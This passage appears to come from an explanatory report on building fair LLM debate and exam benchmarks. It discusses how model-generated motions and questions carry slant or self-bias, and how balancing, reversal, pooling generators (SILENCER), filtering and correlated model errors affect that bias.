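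It helps to balance each topic separately. If PRO were hopeful on every technology motion and gloomy on every farming motion, the set would be balanced overall, but a model that was good at arguing for hopeful claims about technology would still benefit. The FlipAct test set applies this to questions with known answers. It excludes situations whose answers were all the same and balances yes and no answers within each of the remaining 180.

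The balance between yes and no answers matters because it can change a model's score. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Qwen3.5-27B was right on 62% of the questions and on 90% of those where the correct answer was no. Since the set is split evenly between yes and no, the model must have been right on only about 34% of those where the answer was yes. With the same accuracy on each kind of question, it would have scored about 79% if 80% of the answers had been no, and about 45% if 80% had been yes.

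Reversing a motion takes one short rewrite, but a clumsy rewrite can make PRO's job harder, so the reversed motions need checking too. Proposals are awkward to reverse because PRO then has to defend the status quo, which is usually CON's job, as in *Schools should not license AI tutors*. Reversal also doesn't make either side of an uneven motion easier to argue, so these motions will still hide differences in skill. Running both versions of every motion would measure the imbalance as well as cancel the slant, but it would double the number of debates.

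Fixed templates also leave the generator fewer choices. Gemini 2.5 Flash both writes questions for *SOMA* and takes the test, so *SOMA* has it fill in fixed templates and derives the answers from existing annotations by rule. A motion template might be "Over the next twenty years, ___ will do more ___ than ___ to city life", with a program choosing the subject and the order of "good" and "harm". Templates would probably make the debates repetitive, though.

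### Motions from people

Taking motions from human tournaments removes the generator's tendencies, and tournament organisers have often considered balance already. But vetting takes experts time, and strict vetting like that of Wang and colleagues leaves few motions. The motions can still be uneven, as the 7–25 result at Penn shows, and people have their own tendencies, such as preferring proposals to forecasts. Well-known motions and arguments about them may also be in the models' training data.

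A mixed approach is to take only the topics from people, have a model write both a hopeful and a gloomy motion on each, and pick one by coin flip. This would keep the model's preferences out of the two decisions that matter most for slant, which are the topic and whether the motion is hopeful or gloomy. It should work better than just telling a model to avoid optimism, since a warning had little effect in OptimismBench.

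### Rewording and filtering

If a generator writes motions in a style that suits itself, another model could reword them, but the measured benefit is small. When Yuan and colleagues had models reword each other's exam questions, average self-bias fell from 0.121 to 0.107 in mathematics and from 0.080 to 0.076 in language understanding, but didn't fall in commonsense reasoning. Xu and colleagues also warn that the second model may add biases of its own. A faithful paraphrase of a hopeful claim keeps its hopeful framing, so rewording can't correct slant.

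Xu and colleagues tried filtering for diversity instead. They scored each text by how many short sequences of characters it shared with the five most similar texts from the same model. They kept the 50 lowest-scoring texts out of every 200, so a developer who wants 100 texts has to generate 400.

The fair comparison is with 50 texts chosen at random, since that is what a developer would have without the filter:

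| Self-bias when writing the test only | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 random texts | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| 50 most diverse texts | −0.170 | −0.195 | +0.045 |

Negative numbers indicate bias toward the model that wrote the test, so filtering removed just under a fifth of the bias for Gemini and GPT-4.1. Xu and colleagues call the effect more modest for Claude, but in their figures Claude's score changed the most. When the models also graded the translations, filtering had no significant effect on GPT-4.1's bias.

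These texts were in Aymara and Bemba, where repetition was part of the problem, so filtering English motions would probably achieve less. Filtering could remove twenty near-copies of one motion about AI tutors, but motions with very different wording can still all have a hopeful framing.

### SILENCER

Yuan and colleagues' procedure, SILENCER, combines several generators. It was designed for exams and has five steps:

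1. Each generator lists features that questions could have, such as a topic, with possible values for each. It then merges the good suggestions from all the lists and writes questions from the merged list.
2. A randomly chosen generator rewords each question without changing its meaning.
3. All the generators answer the question, and the one that wrote it uses their answers and reasoning to correct its answer key.
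4. A program starts by giving every generator's test equal weight and calculates each model's weighted average score. It then checks how closely the scores on each test correlate with these averages, gives more weight to tests with higher correlations, and repeats the process until the weights settle.
5. The program draws questions from the tests in proportion to their weights.

The table shows how much each part helped. The correlation is between models' scores on the generated test and on a human-made one.

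| Version | Mathematics: self-bias | Mathematics: correlation | Language: self-bias | Language: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 0.121 | 0.786 | 0.080 | 0.682 |
| Merged lists only | 0.118 | 0.789 | 0.075 | 0.691 |
| Rewording only | 0.107 | 0.795 | 0.076 | 0.684 |
| Corrected keys only | 0.111 | 0.830 | 0.058 | 0.706 |
| All three | 0.100 | 0.837 | 0.052 | 0.715 |
| All three, pooled equally | 0.022 | 0.922 | 0.008 | 0.795 |
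| All three, pooled by weight | 0.014 | 0.939 | 0.001 | 0.834 |

The full procedure raised the correlation from 0.655 to 0.833, averaged over three subjects and two ways of generating questions. It used about 30% more tokens, the units of text that developers pay for.

Most of the drop in self-bias came from pooling questions from several generators, and much of that is dilution. When three models each write a third of the test, each has an advantage only on its own third. That alone would reduce the self-bias of 0.100 in mathematics to 0.033, and Yuan and colleagues measured 0.031. With seven generators, dilution would give 0.014, and they measured 0.008. The weights made almost no difference with three generators, reducing self-bias only from 0.031 to 0.030.

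Much of this would work for debates too. Generators could pool their topics, and an organiser could mix their motions in equal numbers. Of the three changes to individual questions, correcting the answer keys improved the correlation most, but it has no equivalent in debates because motions have no answer keys. The weights would also be hard to estimate, because each generator's motions would need enough debates to rank the models from those debates alone.

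### When all the generators lean the same way

Pooling works if the generators lean in different directions. If three generators write 75%, 80% and 85% hopeful motions, the pooled set is 80% hopeful, and adding a fourth like them won't help. SILENCER's weights could make the slant worse. If six generators share a slant that affects the scores and a seventh lacks it, the seventh's results will agree least with the average, so its motions will get the least weight.

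Agreement between generators can't rule out a slant they share. *DevBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing code, compared tasks from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 and found no significant advantage for models from the same company as the generator. The rankings from the three sets of tasks correlated at 0.91 or higher. That is good evidence against favouritism in coding tasks, but three generators with the same slant would also produce similar rankings.

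Different models may share leanings. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), different models' answers to open-ended requests had average similarity scores of 71% to 82%, and some shared whole phrases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so newer generators might be more alike than older ones.

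Forecasts give a rough idea of how much this matters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77. It puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

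independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2, and no number of such models would be worth more than 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. The leanings of models that write motions may be less similar than this, but nobody has measured them.

The number of companies behind a group of generators is therefore a poor measure of how varied the group is. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how similarly the models behave. A simple version for motions would be to code 100 from each generator and compare what share have a hopeful PRO side.

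If every generator's share of hopeful motions is high, the slant will remain even if the organiser uses more generators, has them reword each other's motions and filters for diversity. Random reversal will still remove it, because it makes each motion equally likely to be hopeful or gloomy. But if all the generators also tend to write about technology, reversal will produce an even mix of hopeful and gloomy motions about technology. To fix that, the organiser has to stop the models from choosing the topics and use a list written by people or a random draw like the one in syncIALO.
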